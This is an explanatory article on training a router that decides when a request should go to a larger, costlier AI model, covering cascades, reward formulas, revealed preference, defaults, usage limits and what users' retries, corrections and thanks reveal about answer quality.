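# Learning from user behaviour when to use a larger AI model

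## The decision between a small and a large model, and the feedback that could train it

Model routing is the practice of choosing which of several AI models will answer each request. The models are large language models, programs that write text one small piece (a token) at a time, and they differ widely in size. A larger model costs more to run and usually takes longer, but succeeds at harder tasks. A service that offers several models can let users pick one from a menu, or it can use a router, a component that chooses automatically. The service also records which model users picked, when they switched, and whether they asked again or moved on. It might be able to use these records to train a router to recognise which requests need the larger model, but they were not designed for that purpose, which causes most of the difficulty.

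### Why services run several models

The most obvious reason to choose a smaller model is price. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists four current Claude models. In November 2026, the most expensive cost 8 dollars per million tokens read and 40 dollars per million written, while the cheapest started at 10 cents and 50 cents, an eightieth as much. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a hundredfold price gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026. Each level in such a range is called a tier.

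According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, the company's classes of model differ mainly in how hard a problem they can reliably solve, and in price and speed. Anthropic does not recommend one class for finance and another for science. A router therefore has to estimate how difficult each request is. Requests vary so much in difficulty that using a single model for all of them is wasteful. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that simple requests use more resources than they need on a powerful model, while complex ones may be too hard for a small model.

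Token prices probably exaggerate the difference in cost between small and large models. Anthropic advises customers to start with its most capable generally available model, because it often finishes a task in fewer turns and with less thinking, and so can cost less per task despite a higher price per token. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice, but the mechanism is real enough that a router should weigh the cost of completing the task rather than the price per token.

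Stating the problem requires only two tiers: a small model that is cheaper and faster, and a large model that is more capable. A "reasoning" mode, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, counts as a large model.

### Deciding before the answer, or escalating after it

A router in the strict sense decides once, before any model has written anything. It can use only the request, the conversation so far, and any information it has about the models. The simplest routers use rules of thumb based on the length of the text or the rarity of its words. Others are trained classifiers that predict which model can handle the request, and some, as Moslem and Kelleher note, adapt over time to how users respond. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published when GPT-5 launched, describes a router that chooses between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type of conversation,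 its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit instructions such as "think hard about this".

The alternative is to let the small model try first and call the large one only if the answer looks inadequate. Researchers call this a cascade, and the step up to the large model an escalation. A cascade has the advantage of seeing an answer, which is much better evidence of difficulty than the question is. However, *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) points out that a cascade incurs the cost and delay of every model it tries. A router incurs those of only one model, plus its own overhead, which is typically negligible.

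Whether escalation is worth that extra cost depends on how well the service can tell a bad answer from a good one. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from a pool of eight models and ran them on five benchmarks, using nine scores to decide when to escalate. Most of these scores measured the model's confidence in its own answer. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons and never added more than 0.43 points, which gives some support for considering only one small and one large model.

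Bouchard's analysis also explains why using a good confidence score to decide when to escalate can help less than expected. Escalating helps only when the small model is wrong and the large model is right. If the score mainly reflects how hard a request is for any model, many of the escalated requests will be ones that the large model gets wrong too.

The two approaches are easy to combine. *Cluster, Route, Escalate* (2026) sends hard requests straight to the strong model, which avoids the cost of trying a small model first. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) treats the whole process as a series of decisions, and at each step the system either calls a particular model or stops.

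### What reinforcement learning from human feedback usually means

Reinforcement learning adjusts a system to increase its reward, a number assigned to each of its actions. This number is easy to define for a chess program, but nobody knows how to write a formula for the helpfulness of an answer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead derives the reward from people's judgements.

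Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the training recipe that was standard around the launch of ChatGPT. Developers first train a model on about ten thousand examples of questions and good answers. People then mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score any answer. Finally, the first model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and training pushes the first model towards answers that score higher, with a penalty if it drifts too far from where it started. Later recipes have many more stages, some of which use a program to check answers, as in mathematics, and reward the correct ones.

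The step from comparisons to scores rests on a statistical model from 1952, named after Bradley and Terry, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* calls the backbone of reward modelling. If answer A has score r(A) and answer B has score r(B), then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring option a chance of about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Training the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

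This formula uses only the differences between scores. Lambert stresses that the chosen answer in a comparison is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative shown. Both answers may be right, or both wrong. This does little harm when teaching a model to write better, but a router needs to know whether the small model's answer would have been good enough, and the comparison doesn't show that.

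### How the routing case differs

In ordinary RLHF, the rewarded action is a complete answer, and each prompt has practically endless possible answers. A router's action is to choose between two models, which stay unchanged. It only has to learn how much better one model would do than the other on a given request. Both problems usually have a single step, with one action and one reward per request.

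The other difference lies in the reward. A router that learned from quality alone would send nearly everything to the large model, because the large model is nearly always at least a little better. The reward has to charge for what the better answer cost. In its simplest form it is

reward = V × p − c − w × t

where V is the value of a successful answer, p the chance that the chosen model succeeds on this request, c the price of its answer, t the time the user waits and w the charge per second of waiting.

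Versions of this formula appear across the literature. In *Causal LLM Routing* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2025), the router maximises quality minus a weight times cost, where the weight expresses how much the user minds paying. Zellinger and Thomson instead add up losses: the price of the answer, a price for each second of latency, and a price of error if the answer is wrong. If the price of error equals V, their reward differs from the one above only by a constant, so the two rank the models identically.

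The terms vary widely in their examples. For a hospital that uses a model to take medical notes, they suggest that a mistake costs more than 100 dollars and a minute's delay perhaps one dollar. For a search box in an online shop, a mistake might cost a dollar, while every extra tenth of a second drives customers away. Waiting time may also affect how users judge quality. They want answers sooner, but Lambert observes that since reasoning models arrived, users can take a very quick reply as a sign of a less intelligent model.

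Price and delay are easy to record, but the chance of success, p, is hard to estimate. Once a model has answered, p is replaced by a definite outcome, success or failure, which the service can seldom observe directly.

### A worked example

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests, of which 800 are easy and 200 hard. The small model succeeds on 95% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, and the large model on 97% and 80%. An answer costs 1 cent from the small model and 5 cents from the large one, a success is worth 50 cents, and waiting time doesn't matter for now. These numbers are invented, but routing is worth considering only when, as here, the gap between the models is small on easy requests and wide on hard ones.

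| Policy | Successes | Value of successes | Cost of answers | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model for everything | 860 | 430 dollars | 10 dollars | 420 dollars |
| Large model for everything | 936 | 468 dollars | 50 dollars | 418 dollars |
| Large model for hard requests only | 920 | 460 dollars | 18 dollars | 442 dollars |

Separating hard requests from easy ones shows the reason. On a hard request, the large model raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points. If a success is worth 50 cents, that increase is worth 15 cents, and the large model costs 4 cents more. On an easy request it adds only 2 points, worth 1 cent, for the same extra cost. Sending a hard request to the large model therefore gains 11 cents, while sending an easy one loses 3. A router trained on quality alone would produce the result in the second row, the worst of the three.

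The 442-dollar figure applies only if the router can tell hard requests from easy ones without error. A real router will be unsure, and should send a request to the large model whenever the chance that it is hard exceeds 3/(3 + 11), or about 21%. In this traffic 20% of requests are hard, so a router that knows nothing about a given request should only slightly prefer the small model, which is why the first two rows differ by only 2 dollars. Nearly all the benefit comes from information about individual requests.

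The result is also sensitive to V. Below about 13 cents a success, the large model isn't worth its price even on hard requests. Above 2 dollars, it is worth its price on easy ones too, so every request should go to it. Zellinger and Thomson reach a similar conclusion from measurements. In their tests on difficult mathematics questions with 2025 models, a single large model often beat a cascade once a mistake cost 10 cents or more, and they advise anyone automating serious work to use the most powerful model available. However, their questions were all hard, so the tests could show little of the saving from sending easy requests to a small model, which was worth 24 dollars in the example above. Delay favours the small model. If the large model takes 20 seconds longer, a waiting charge of 0.55 cents a second, or about 20 dollars an hour, wipes out its 11-cent advantage on a hard request.

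Escalation could do better still if a free and perfect check caught the small model's failures. The small model would answer every request for 10 dollars and fail 140 times, and the large model would retry those failures for another 7 dollars. However the two models' failures overlap, the large model would answer at least 76 of the 140 successfully, bringing the net value to at least 451 dollars. No such check exists for most requests. The closest substitute is the user, who reads the answer and often knows whether it helped.

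The example so far has counted the user's benefit and the provider's expense together, but in practice they belong to different parties. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) separates them. A subscriber who pays a flat fee gets V × p minus a penalty for the delay from each attempt. The provider pays for the computing, and loses something if the user gives up and perhaps cancels. When both models are worth the wait, users in Mahmood's analysis keep asking until they succeed, and the provider does best with whichever model has the lower cost per success. For the hard requests above, the small model costs 2 cents per success (1 cent divided by 0.5) and the large one 6.25 cents, so the provider would choose the small model. The user, who bears only the delay, would do better with the large model whenever its answer takes less than 1.6 times as long as the small model's.

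The analysis assumes that every retry is as likely to succeed as the first try. This overstates the small model's chances, because a request it has failed once will often fail again. But the conflict of interest doesn't depend on this assumption. A reward that counts V in full gives the user's interests more weight than a provider's own accounts might.

### What usage can supply

Mahmood also points out that a provider can infer failure from a follow-up prompt or an explicit complaint, without knowing whether the answer was correct. Training a router on usage relies on the same idea, and the clearest public statement of it is in OpenAI's system card of August 2025. The company wrote that it trains its router continuously on signals including when users switch models, how often people prefer one response to another, and correctness where it can be measured. It did not explain there how it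 weighs these signals against one another or against cost. The router met a backlash from ChatGPT's users within days, as Fortune (2025) reported, and OpenAI was already planning to merge the fast and reasoning models into one. A merged model would still have to determine how much computing to use for each request.

Correctness has to be measured on tasks with a checkable answer, not from users' behaviour. Users provide three kinds of evidence, each about a different part of the reward.

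- **Choices made before seeing an answer.** Someone opens the menu and picks the large model for a contract and the small one for a recipe. This is evidence of what the user expects and how much the task matters, so it speaks to V and to the user's guess at p.
- **Reactions to one answer.** The user retries, corrects the model, copies the text or moves on to something else. Such implicit feedback bears on whether the answer succeeded, but only for the model that gave it.
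- **Comparisons of two answers.** The user sees two answers to the same request and prefers one, either because the service displayed both or because the user ran the request again on another model. If one answer came from each model, this bears directly on the gap between them, though a preference alone does not establish that the losing answer would have failed.

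## What a user's choice of model does and does not reveal

People who pick a model from a menu have only their own request, the names on the menu and what they remember of earlier answers to go on. A service could use their picks as labels for training a router, treating the requests for which people chose the large model as the ones that need it and the rest as ones that don't. It could treat other behaviour the same way, such as leaving the default in place, switching models in the middle of a conversation or paying for a plan with larger models. Whether these choices make good labels depends on why people make them.

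### Who picks the large model

The fullest public evidence comes from the March edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sampled 1 million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026, drawn from its consumer website, Claude.ai, and its API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. It matched conversations to tasks in O*NET, a US government catalogue of occupations and their tasks, and valued each task at the average hourly wage of the American workers who do it.

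Claude then came in three classes, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, in rising order of capability and price. Sonnet was the default on Claude.ai, but Opus accounted for 51% of use on paid accounts. Its share was 55% for computing and mathematical tasks, such as writing software, and 45% for educational ones. Individual occupations differed more: 34% of software developers' tasks on Claude.ai involved Opus, against 12% of tutors'. Both figures are well below 51%, probably because Anthropic did not limit them to paid accounts. The free plan did not include Opus, according to Anthropic's *Choosing the right Claude model*. Across occupations, the Opus share rose by 1.5 percentage points on Claude.ai and 2.8 points on the API for every additional $10 of hourly wage.

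Anthropic concludes that users match the model to the task. The figures fit that conclusion, but the effect on Claude.ai is modest. The trend implies that people use Opus only 7.5 percentage points more often for a task worth 80 dollars an hour than for one worth 30. This may be partly because wages are a poor measure of how much work a request involves. In a later edition of the Index, Anthropic found that conversations on pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens as those on statistical assistants' tasks, although pharmacists earn nearly three times as much.

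The March report offers several explanations for users' choices. Technical users may notice that Opus performs better and deliberately switch from Sonnet. Others may have learned to keep simple tasks on Sonnet to avoid hitting their usage limits. Most educational tasks may be easy enough for Sonnet, or students may watch their limits more closely than other people do. A router should send educational tasks to the small model if they are easy, but if students are only saving their allowance, some of their requests need the large model and aren't getting it.

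The gap has at least two other possible explanations. The figures compare conversations, not the choices one person makes for different tasks. If programmers always used Opus and students never did, the same gap would appear without anyone matching a model to a task. The sampled week also coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, so curiosity may have temporarily raised the use of Opus.

Anthropic suggests that the slope is steeper on the API because people who run automated workflows have more reason to switch models than people using a website. Developers also pay for each token, and one model name in their code can apply to thousands of requests. API records may therefore reflect decisions made more carefully, but far fewer decisions than requests.

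### Conditions for reading a preference from a choice

In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory of demand on observed purchases alone, without assumptions about buyers' thoughts. This approach, which infers what people want from what they do, became known as revealed preference. If a shopper could have afforded either of two baskets and took the first, economists infer that the shopper prefers it. The approach also requires that the shopper not take the second basket on another day when both are still affordable, because that would be inconsistent with the first choice.

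A user's choice of model reveals their preference only if they know the options, notice that they have a choice, can afford either model, and correctly predict how each would answer. The shopper in Samuelson's theory of revealed preference can inspect both baskets before paying, but a user can't compare the two answers before choosing a model, so even a free and careful choice reveals only what the user expected.

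Later work relaxed the assumption that people notice every option. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) shows what an observer can still infer when people choose only among the options they have noticed. Suppose someone picks B from A, B and C, but picks C once A is removed. They must have noticed A, because removing an unnoticed option should not change their choice, and so they preferred B to A. This test needs at least three options. If the only options are a small and a large model, a user who picks the small one has to pick it again when the large one is removed, so the observer can't tell whether they had noticed the large one. *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2014) instead gives each option its own probability of being noticed. An option can then be chosen rarely because few people like it or because few people notice it.

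### Defaults and remembered choices

On most services, the provider chooses the model for users who don't pick one. In Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, the default on the Pro plan changed from Sonnet 5 to Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. Pro subscribers who had never chosen a model switched to Opus 5.5, the larger model, when they updated the software. Anyone who compared usage before and after would find a sharp rise in the larger model's share, even though users' preferences hadn't changed.

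In the later Index, Anthropic found that Opus handled 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of conversations in chat and in Cowork, its tool for office work. Defaults probably also explain part of this gap. Programmers may want Opus more, but Claude Code has also had Opus as its default on the more expensive plans, while free chat users could not select it. Similarly, the use of reasoning in OpenAI's ChatGPT jumped when ChatGPT began to choose it for people.

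In Claude's chat products, a new conversation starts on the model the user last selected, as Anthropic's *Set a default model for your organization* explains, so one choice can carry over to many later tasks. Someone who switches to Opus on Monday for a difficult contract may still be using it on Thursday to convert cups into grams. The records would then appear to show dozens of choices of the large model, though the user made only one. The same page describes an option for companies to start every new conversation on the default model. Users would then have to choose another model each time they wanted it in a new chat, which would make the records much more useful for training. The setting doesn't override choices users have already made in existing projects.

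In Claude Code's model menu, pressing Enter switches the model and saves it as the user's default, while pressing "s" switches it for the current session only. A switch for one session is fairly good evidence about the current task, while a saved default is better evidence about the user. This interpretation depends on the software version, because for a few releases the ordinary command applied only to the current session.

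Sometimes the user did not choose the model. When an administrator sets a new default, it replaces the model each member had selected. Claude Code can move a request to another model when the first is overloaded or when safety filters flag the content. After a safety switch, the session stays on the new model until the user changes it back. One setting uses Opus for planning and Sonnet for carrying out the plan. An older version, described in Anthropic's *Available models*, moved certain subscribers from Opus to Sonnet once they reached a usage threshold. Training data needs to record who or what made each change, because otherwise a router could learn from these records that the user had decided Sonnet was good enough.

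A user's choice also depends partly on how the interface words the options, though the evidence for this is thinner. *From Perception to Action* (2026) observes that commercial chatbots present the choice between models as one of performance and cost. The researchers built a prototype with five changes to the interface, one of which presented switching modes as a way to save energy. They conclude that such changes can improve routine behaviour, but that resource-intensive interactions also need changes to the models and the systems behind them.

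It may not be obvious which option is larger, because many services now let users choose how much a model reasons as well as which model to use. OpenAI tells its customers that GPT-6 Astra on low effort can outperform the cheaper Sol model on high effort. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Anthropic advises people to set effort as a general preference for their kind of work rather than task by task. If users follow that advice, their effort setting reveals something about their work as a whole but very little about any single request.

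### What the large model costs a subscriber

On a monthly subscription, each message to the large model usually uses up part of an allowance. OpenAI estimates that a ChatGPT Plus subscriber using its Work and Codex tools can send 5 to 45 messages to GPT-6 Astra in five hours, or 350 to 3,000 to GPT-6 Luna. One message to Astra therefore uses roughly as much of the allowance as 70 messages to Luna.

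How much a user gives up by choosing Astra depends on how close they are to their limit. Someone who never reaches it gives up nothing, so their choosing Astra for a recipe doesn't indicate how hard the recipe is. For a heavy user, the same choice may use up the capacity for an afternoon's programming. Shortly before the allowance resets, that user gives up almost nothing, because any unused allowance is about to expire. One person could therefore make different choices for identical requests on the same day. A router trained on these choices without data on the remaining allowance might learn that requests become easier as people approach their limits.

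A user's choice of model can also depend on what else draws on the same allowance. From December 2026, according to OpenAI's *Understanding ChatGPT and Codex usage limits*, Plus, Pro and Business customers have one allowance for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. It is counted in tokens, and the fast "Instant" chat is exempt. Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how large the new limits would be. A programmer who asks a reasoning model about a holiday will have less left for code, while asking Instant doesn't reduce the allowance. Some people will choose Instant more often for that reason alone, and they may not know exactly how much of the allowance they are saving.

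Users can be wrong about a model's price even if they read the terms carefully. ifanr's *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes a billing error at the launch of GPT-6.2 that gave most users an unintended discount. After the correction, they would reach their limits 40% faster with GPT-6.2 Astra and 25% faster with GPT-6.2 Sol than in the week before. Users' choices in the weeks before and after the correction are not comparable unless the service adjusts for the change.

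Paying for a higher plan can reveal little about which requests need a better model, even though real money is involved, because a plan bundles model access with usage allowances. The same report quotes a user who kept a ChatGPT subscription mainly because chat still worked when the Codex allowance was down to 1%. That user was paying for quantity. The plan also determines what users can choose later without paying more. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* explains that Max subscribers can spend up to half their weekly limit on Fable, the tier above Opus, at no extra cost. On the cheaper Pro plan, outside launch offers, subscribers pay for Fable as they go. A Pro subscriber who never uses Fable may therefore have harder problems than a Max subscriber who always uses it.

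Researchers disagree about how strongly people respond to price. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked paying users what they would do if their subscription became 25% more expensive. Of 69 ChatGPT subscribers, 43.5% said they would keep their plan. Another 21.7% expected to move to a cheaper one, 20.3% to leave for a rival service, and 14.5% to give up AI tools altogether. The last figure is hard to believe, and respondents did not have to act on their answers. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many companies' models, and concluded that overall demand responds little to price. It found that businesses pay for expensive models for critical tasks, while hobbyists use cheap ones. However, the expensive models also tend to be better, so a comparison across models cannot easily separate a weak response to price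 from a strong response to quality.

OpenRouter's data also show why market share can be a poor measure of users' preferences. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights, processed about 80% of the marketplace's tokens from May to September 2025. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, against $0.23 for open models with about 90% of their performance. The paper interprets this as revealed preference, with customers paying for reliability and integration and to avoid the trouble of switching. By July 2026, the four leading US laboratories' closed models had only 23% of the traffic, but their absolute use had kept rising. Much of the fall in their share could therefore have come from new traffic going to other models, even if no existing customers had changed their minds.

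### Expectations, habits and attachments

Even a user who knows the options, has noticed the menu and has plenty of allowance can wrongly predict which model will help. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants searched for live events. Those who used a chatbot were randomly assigned an older, smaller model, gpt-4.1-mini, or one of two frontier models, gpt-5.2 and gpt-5.4. There was no evidence that the more capable models improved the search or reduced the effort it took. Someone who picked the newest model for this task would have expected a benefit that, on average, did not appear, and a router trained on their picks would copy the mistake. The experiment covers only one kind of task, which is easy for a modern model, but everyday requests are often of that kind.

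In *One Is Not Enough*, Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026) study how people form such expectations. They asked ten people in their twenties who regularly used at least two AI services to keep a diary for four days, then interviewed them. The participants logged 129 uses, with the reason for choosing the model each time. All ten had a primary model and turned to others when they needed to.

Some participants behaved as a router's designers would hope. One used a fast model for questions about pharmacies and car maintenance, and the strongest available for work, because the time he spent correcting a cheaper model's errors outweighed what he saved on tokens. In terms of the reward formula, he was weighing V and p against c. Another used a slow "thinking" mode for anything that needed logic and went back to the fast mode to change a single word. But only three of the ten described switching according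 to the size and difficulty of the task. Since Pyo and colleagues had looked for people who used different models for different purposes, the proportion among ordinary users is probably lower.

Other reasons had little to do with the request. Three participants stayed with a model because of a good first impression. One had found Claude calm and concise, while ChatGPT seemed to be showing off, and had trusted Claude for writing ever since. Another participant followed AI researchers' recommendations on LinkedIn. Users' attachment to a model's manner can even change a company's plans, as when OpenAI brought back GPT-4o after users complained. A service may want to respect this preference, but it should not train a router to treat it as evidence that GPT-4o is better at algebra.

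Four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar model because they would have had to explain themselves again elsewhere. One said that Gemini knew about his love of birds and that he could spend a day teaching Claude the same things. This obstacle matters most when users move between companies and is much smaller within one service. For example, Anthropic notes that switching models in Claude Code does not clear the conversation, so the new model can read everything the old one wrote. Evidence from people who use several companies' products may therefore overstate how reluctant users are to change tier within one service.

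If a user picks the small model because it is quick, the choice gives information about the waiting charge, w, in the reward formula. It does not show that the user expects the small model's answer to be as good as the large model's. A router that assumes it does will underestimate how often people who have time to wait need the large model. Users may also give the delay too much weight, because they feel it at once, whereas an error may surface only days later.

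Switching mid-conversation seems more informative, since the user has seen at least one answer. Anthropic advises Claude Code users to pick a more capable model when the current one had all the relevant information, clearly tried and still failed. For users who follow that advice, an upward switch is evidence that the previous model failed. But four of Pyo and colleagues' participants switched to check an answer with a second model, including answers they had no particular reason to doubt. Five used different models for different stages of a job, such as one for brainstorming and another for polishing. People who reach a usage limit switch downwards because they have to, and Anthropic's instructions suggest doing so.

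It is also hard to tell why a user stays with the same model. Three participants tended to blame their own instructions when an answer disappointed them, and rewrote the request for the same model. Anyone looking only at model choices would count these users as satisfied, which is one reason to look at retries and corrections too.

Habit is visible on a larger scale in chat records. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analysed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 people who used ChatGPT's models through a research site between April 2023 and May 2024. The number of different tasks a person brought grew linearly with the number of sessions, but the number of ways they phrased requests levelled off at between two and four after about five sessions. These phrasing habits differed from person to person.

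Switching to a new model seemed to disrupt those habits. The site first offered GPT-3.5 and made GPT-4 fully available about six months later, and 246 people used each for more than three sessions. Zhu and colleagues turned the phrasings into vectors and measured how far apart they were. The distances within a person's last few GPT-3.5 sessions clustered near zero. The distances between those sessions and the same person's first few with GPT-4 centred between 0.1 and 0.2, similar to those among a newcomer's first attempts. The difference was highly significant, but its cause is less certain. The study compares distances across the switch with distances before it, and people may have brought different kinds of task to GPT-4, which would also change their phrasing. The 246 had also chosen to try the new model, and there is no comparison group of people who stayed with GPT-3.5.

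The study measured phrasing, so it is only indirect evidence about how people choose between models. If model choices follow a similar pattern, users will stick with their early choices long after the reasons for them have gone, and the weeks after a release will be unusual. People pay attention to the model menu in those weeks, which is useful, but many pick the new model to see what it can do. A service would be unwise to train only on data from those weeks, or to mix it with data from ordinary weeks without labelling it.

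### Two populations behind the same number

Users may stay with a default model because they haven't noticed the alternative or because they don't want it, and the share who switch doesn't show which. Suppose that 7% of users pick the large model when the small one is the default. This could happen because 10% of users notice the option and 70% of those want it, or equally because 70% notice it and 10% of those want it. In the first case, most users would be better off with the large model but have never noticed the option, whereas in the second, most have seen it and decided against it.

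To put a value on the difference, suppose 1,000 people send one request each, with the same mix of easy and hard requests, success rates and prices as in the earlier example. Suppose a success is worth 3 dollars to those who want the large model and 10 cents to those who don't. Using the large model then gains an average of 18.8 cents per request for people who want it and loses about 3.2 cents for those who don't. Suppose also, for now, that people who haven't noticed the option want the large model as often as those who have.

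| | Inattentive population | Uninterested population |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the option | 100 | 700 |
| Pick the large model | 70 | 70 |
| Would gain from the large model | 700 | 100 |
| Gain from the 70 picks | 13 dollars | 13 dollars |
| Gain if everyone got the large model | 122 dollars | −10 dollars |

All gains are relative to using the small model for everyone. If a service cannot tell its users apart, it should give the inattentive population the large model and the uninterested population the small one. A router trained to imitate users' picks would learn to send 7% of requests to the large model for both populations. More data wouldn't help, because it would only make the 7% estimate more precise.

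### Telling the populations apart

The most direct remedy is to change the default for a random sample of users. Let *a* be the share of users who notice the choice and *q* the share of those who want the large model. When the small model is the default, only people who notice and want the large model use it:

share using the large model = a × q

When the large model is the default, everyone who fails to notice the choice uses it as well:

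share using the large model = (1 − a) + a × q

The difference between the two shares is 1 − a, the proportion of users who keep whichever model is the default. Changing the default would raise the large model's share from 7% to 97% in the inattentive population, and from 7% to 37% in the uninterested one. A few dozen users would be enough to tell the two populations apart, although real populations will rarely be so extreme.

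The calculation assumes that the default affects neither who notices the choice nor what they want. Both assumptions could fail. A slow default may annoy people into looking for the menu, and some may take the default as the provider's recommendation. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses the first possibility to estimate inattention. If people consider the alternatives only when the default gets worse, a price rise on the default will change demand for the alternatives by a different amount than an equal price rise on the alternatives would. Among fully attentive buyers the two changes should be the same size, so the gap between them indicates how many buyers were not paying attention.

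Price changes can also help put an upper bound on inattention without a new default. If the large model became free and instant, nearly everyone who knew of it would use it. Its share could reach 70% in the uninterested population, but no more than 10% in the inattentive one. A share above 10% would therefore rule out the inattentive population, provided no announcement of the price cut drew people's attention to the menu.

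Providers often change prices and limits, which creates some natural experiments, though few are clean. Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI restored five-hour limits on Work and Codex for Plus subscribers but not for Pro subscribers. Comparing how each group's choices changed would help estimate how much the limits mattered. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September and reset many subscribers' allowances several times around then, which leaves little more than a week of undisturbed data. Anthropic stopped including Fable 5 in the Pro plan's limits on 19 July 2026 but kept it for Max, which allows a similar comparison, though a one-time credit for eligible Pro users complicates it. The correction of the GPT-6.2 billing error is also useful because the models' price rose within days while the models stayed the same. However, OpenAI gave customers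 a free reset as compensation, so the price rise took effect only gradually for some of them.

None of these methods shows what inattentive people would want if they paid attention. A randomised default measures *a*, but it measures *q* only among those who notice, and they may be unusual. Technical users are probably more likely both to open the menu and to need the large model. Suppose that 10% of users notice and 70% of them want the large model, but only 5% of the other 90% would want it if they noticed. Changing the default would still raise the large model's share from 7% to 97%, exactly as in the inattentive population. Yet only about 115 people in 1,000 would gain, and giving everyone the large model would lose about 7 dollars.

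To learn about everybody else, the service has to ask them. It could show a small random sample of users a menu with nothing preselected that describes both models and how much of their allowance each will use, then let them choose one for their current request. Because the choice has real consequences, this avoids the weakness of asking people what they would do if prices rose. The menu also interrupts users, and some will click anything to dismiss it, so the service should randomize the order of the options. The sample would be even better if it included people at different distances from their usage limits.

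Ordinary records can still contribute something without any experiment, if the service compares each user only with themselves. The probability that user *i* picks the large model for request *j* can take the same form as the Bradley–Terry formula used in reward modelling:

P(i picks the large model for j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(hᵢ + sⱼ)))

Here hᵢ is the user's general leaning towards the large model, including the effects of their plan, habits and attachments, and sⱼ depends on features of the request, such as its subject and length. A user's choices help to estimate s only if they vary, as when someone picks the small model for recipes and the large one for contracts, whatever their general leaning. To rank requests by how much users think they need the large model, the service would have to drop choices carried over from earlier conversations and switches made by software, and include the remaining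 allowance as a separate term. The ranking would not supply the threshold above which the large model is worth its cost, and it would reproduce any mistake that users share, such as expecting a frontier model to be better at finding concerts.

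## Turning users' reactions into a reward

A user who has read an answer knows more about it than one choosing a model from a menu, so what users do after reading it should be better evidence of p, the chance of success, than their choice of model. But users react to get on with their task, not to grade the model, and every common reaction can follow either a good answer or a bad one.

### What people do after an answer

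| Reaction | What it suggests | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Retries the same request | The answer was no use | The user wants several versions to choose from |
| Rephrases the request | The model misunderstood it | The answer helped the user see what they really wanted |
| Corrects the answer | It contained an error | The correction adds a wish that the request left out |
| Complains | The answer failed | The model was right, or rightly refused |
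| Thanks the model | The answer worked | The user is being polite, or hasn't noticed the error yet |
| Copies the text | The user means to use it | The user is pasting it elsewhere to check it |
| Moves on to something else | The matter is settled | The user has given up on it |
| Leaves | The user has what they need | The user has given up, or the phone rang |

Most of the public evidence on these reactions comes from WildChat, a collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations by people who got free access in return for sharing them. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed no view of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) sorted messages from the same collection into different categories, and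 their figures imply that 43% of follow-ups were renewed attempts at the same request. Much of the difference is probably because Jin and colleagues include messages that merely refine or clarify the request.

A refinement may or may not be a sign of failure. *UPSHIFT* (2026) assumes that users intervene, on average, to get a response they will like better, but allows that a follow-up may just take the task further. Someone who asks for a packing list and then for a children's version may have been happy with the first list. Such messages are common in long conversations. Jin and colleagues classed 83% of users' messages after the fifth turn as renewed attempts with feedback. A service should therefore compare reactions at similar points in a conversation, or the model that gets the longer tasks will look worse than it is.

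Users rarely say thanks, and their thanks can be misleading. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, built a classifier for users' reactions, and an early version treated "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise. In a later test, simulated customers dealt with an AI agent but couldn't see whether it had carried out their request. 80% of the attempts that the classifier accepted as successes were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. *GAUGE* (2026) reports a similar result with human raters, who read 150 transcripts from the same customer-service benchmark. Their ratings of satisfaction and helpfulness had almost no correlation with whether the agent had completed the task. Thanks should be better evidence when the user can see the whole result, as with a translation into their own language.

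Copying is an imperfect sign of satisfaction for a different reason. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) treats a copy as the result of both liking an answer and being moved to act on it. Many satisfied users never copy anything, and people copy code and emails far more often than simple facts, such as the boiling point of ethanol. Copy rates are therefore only useful for comparing models on the same kind of request.

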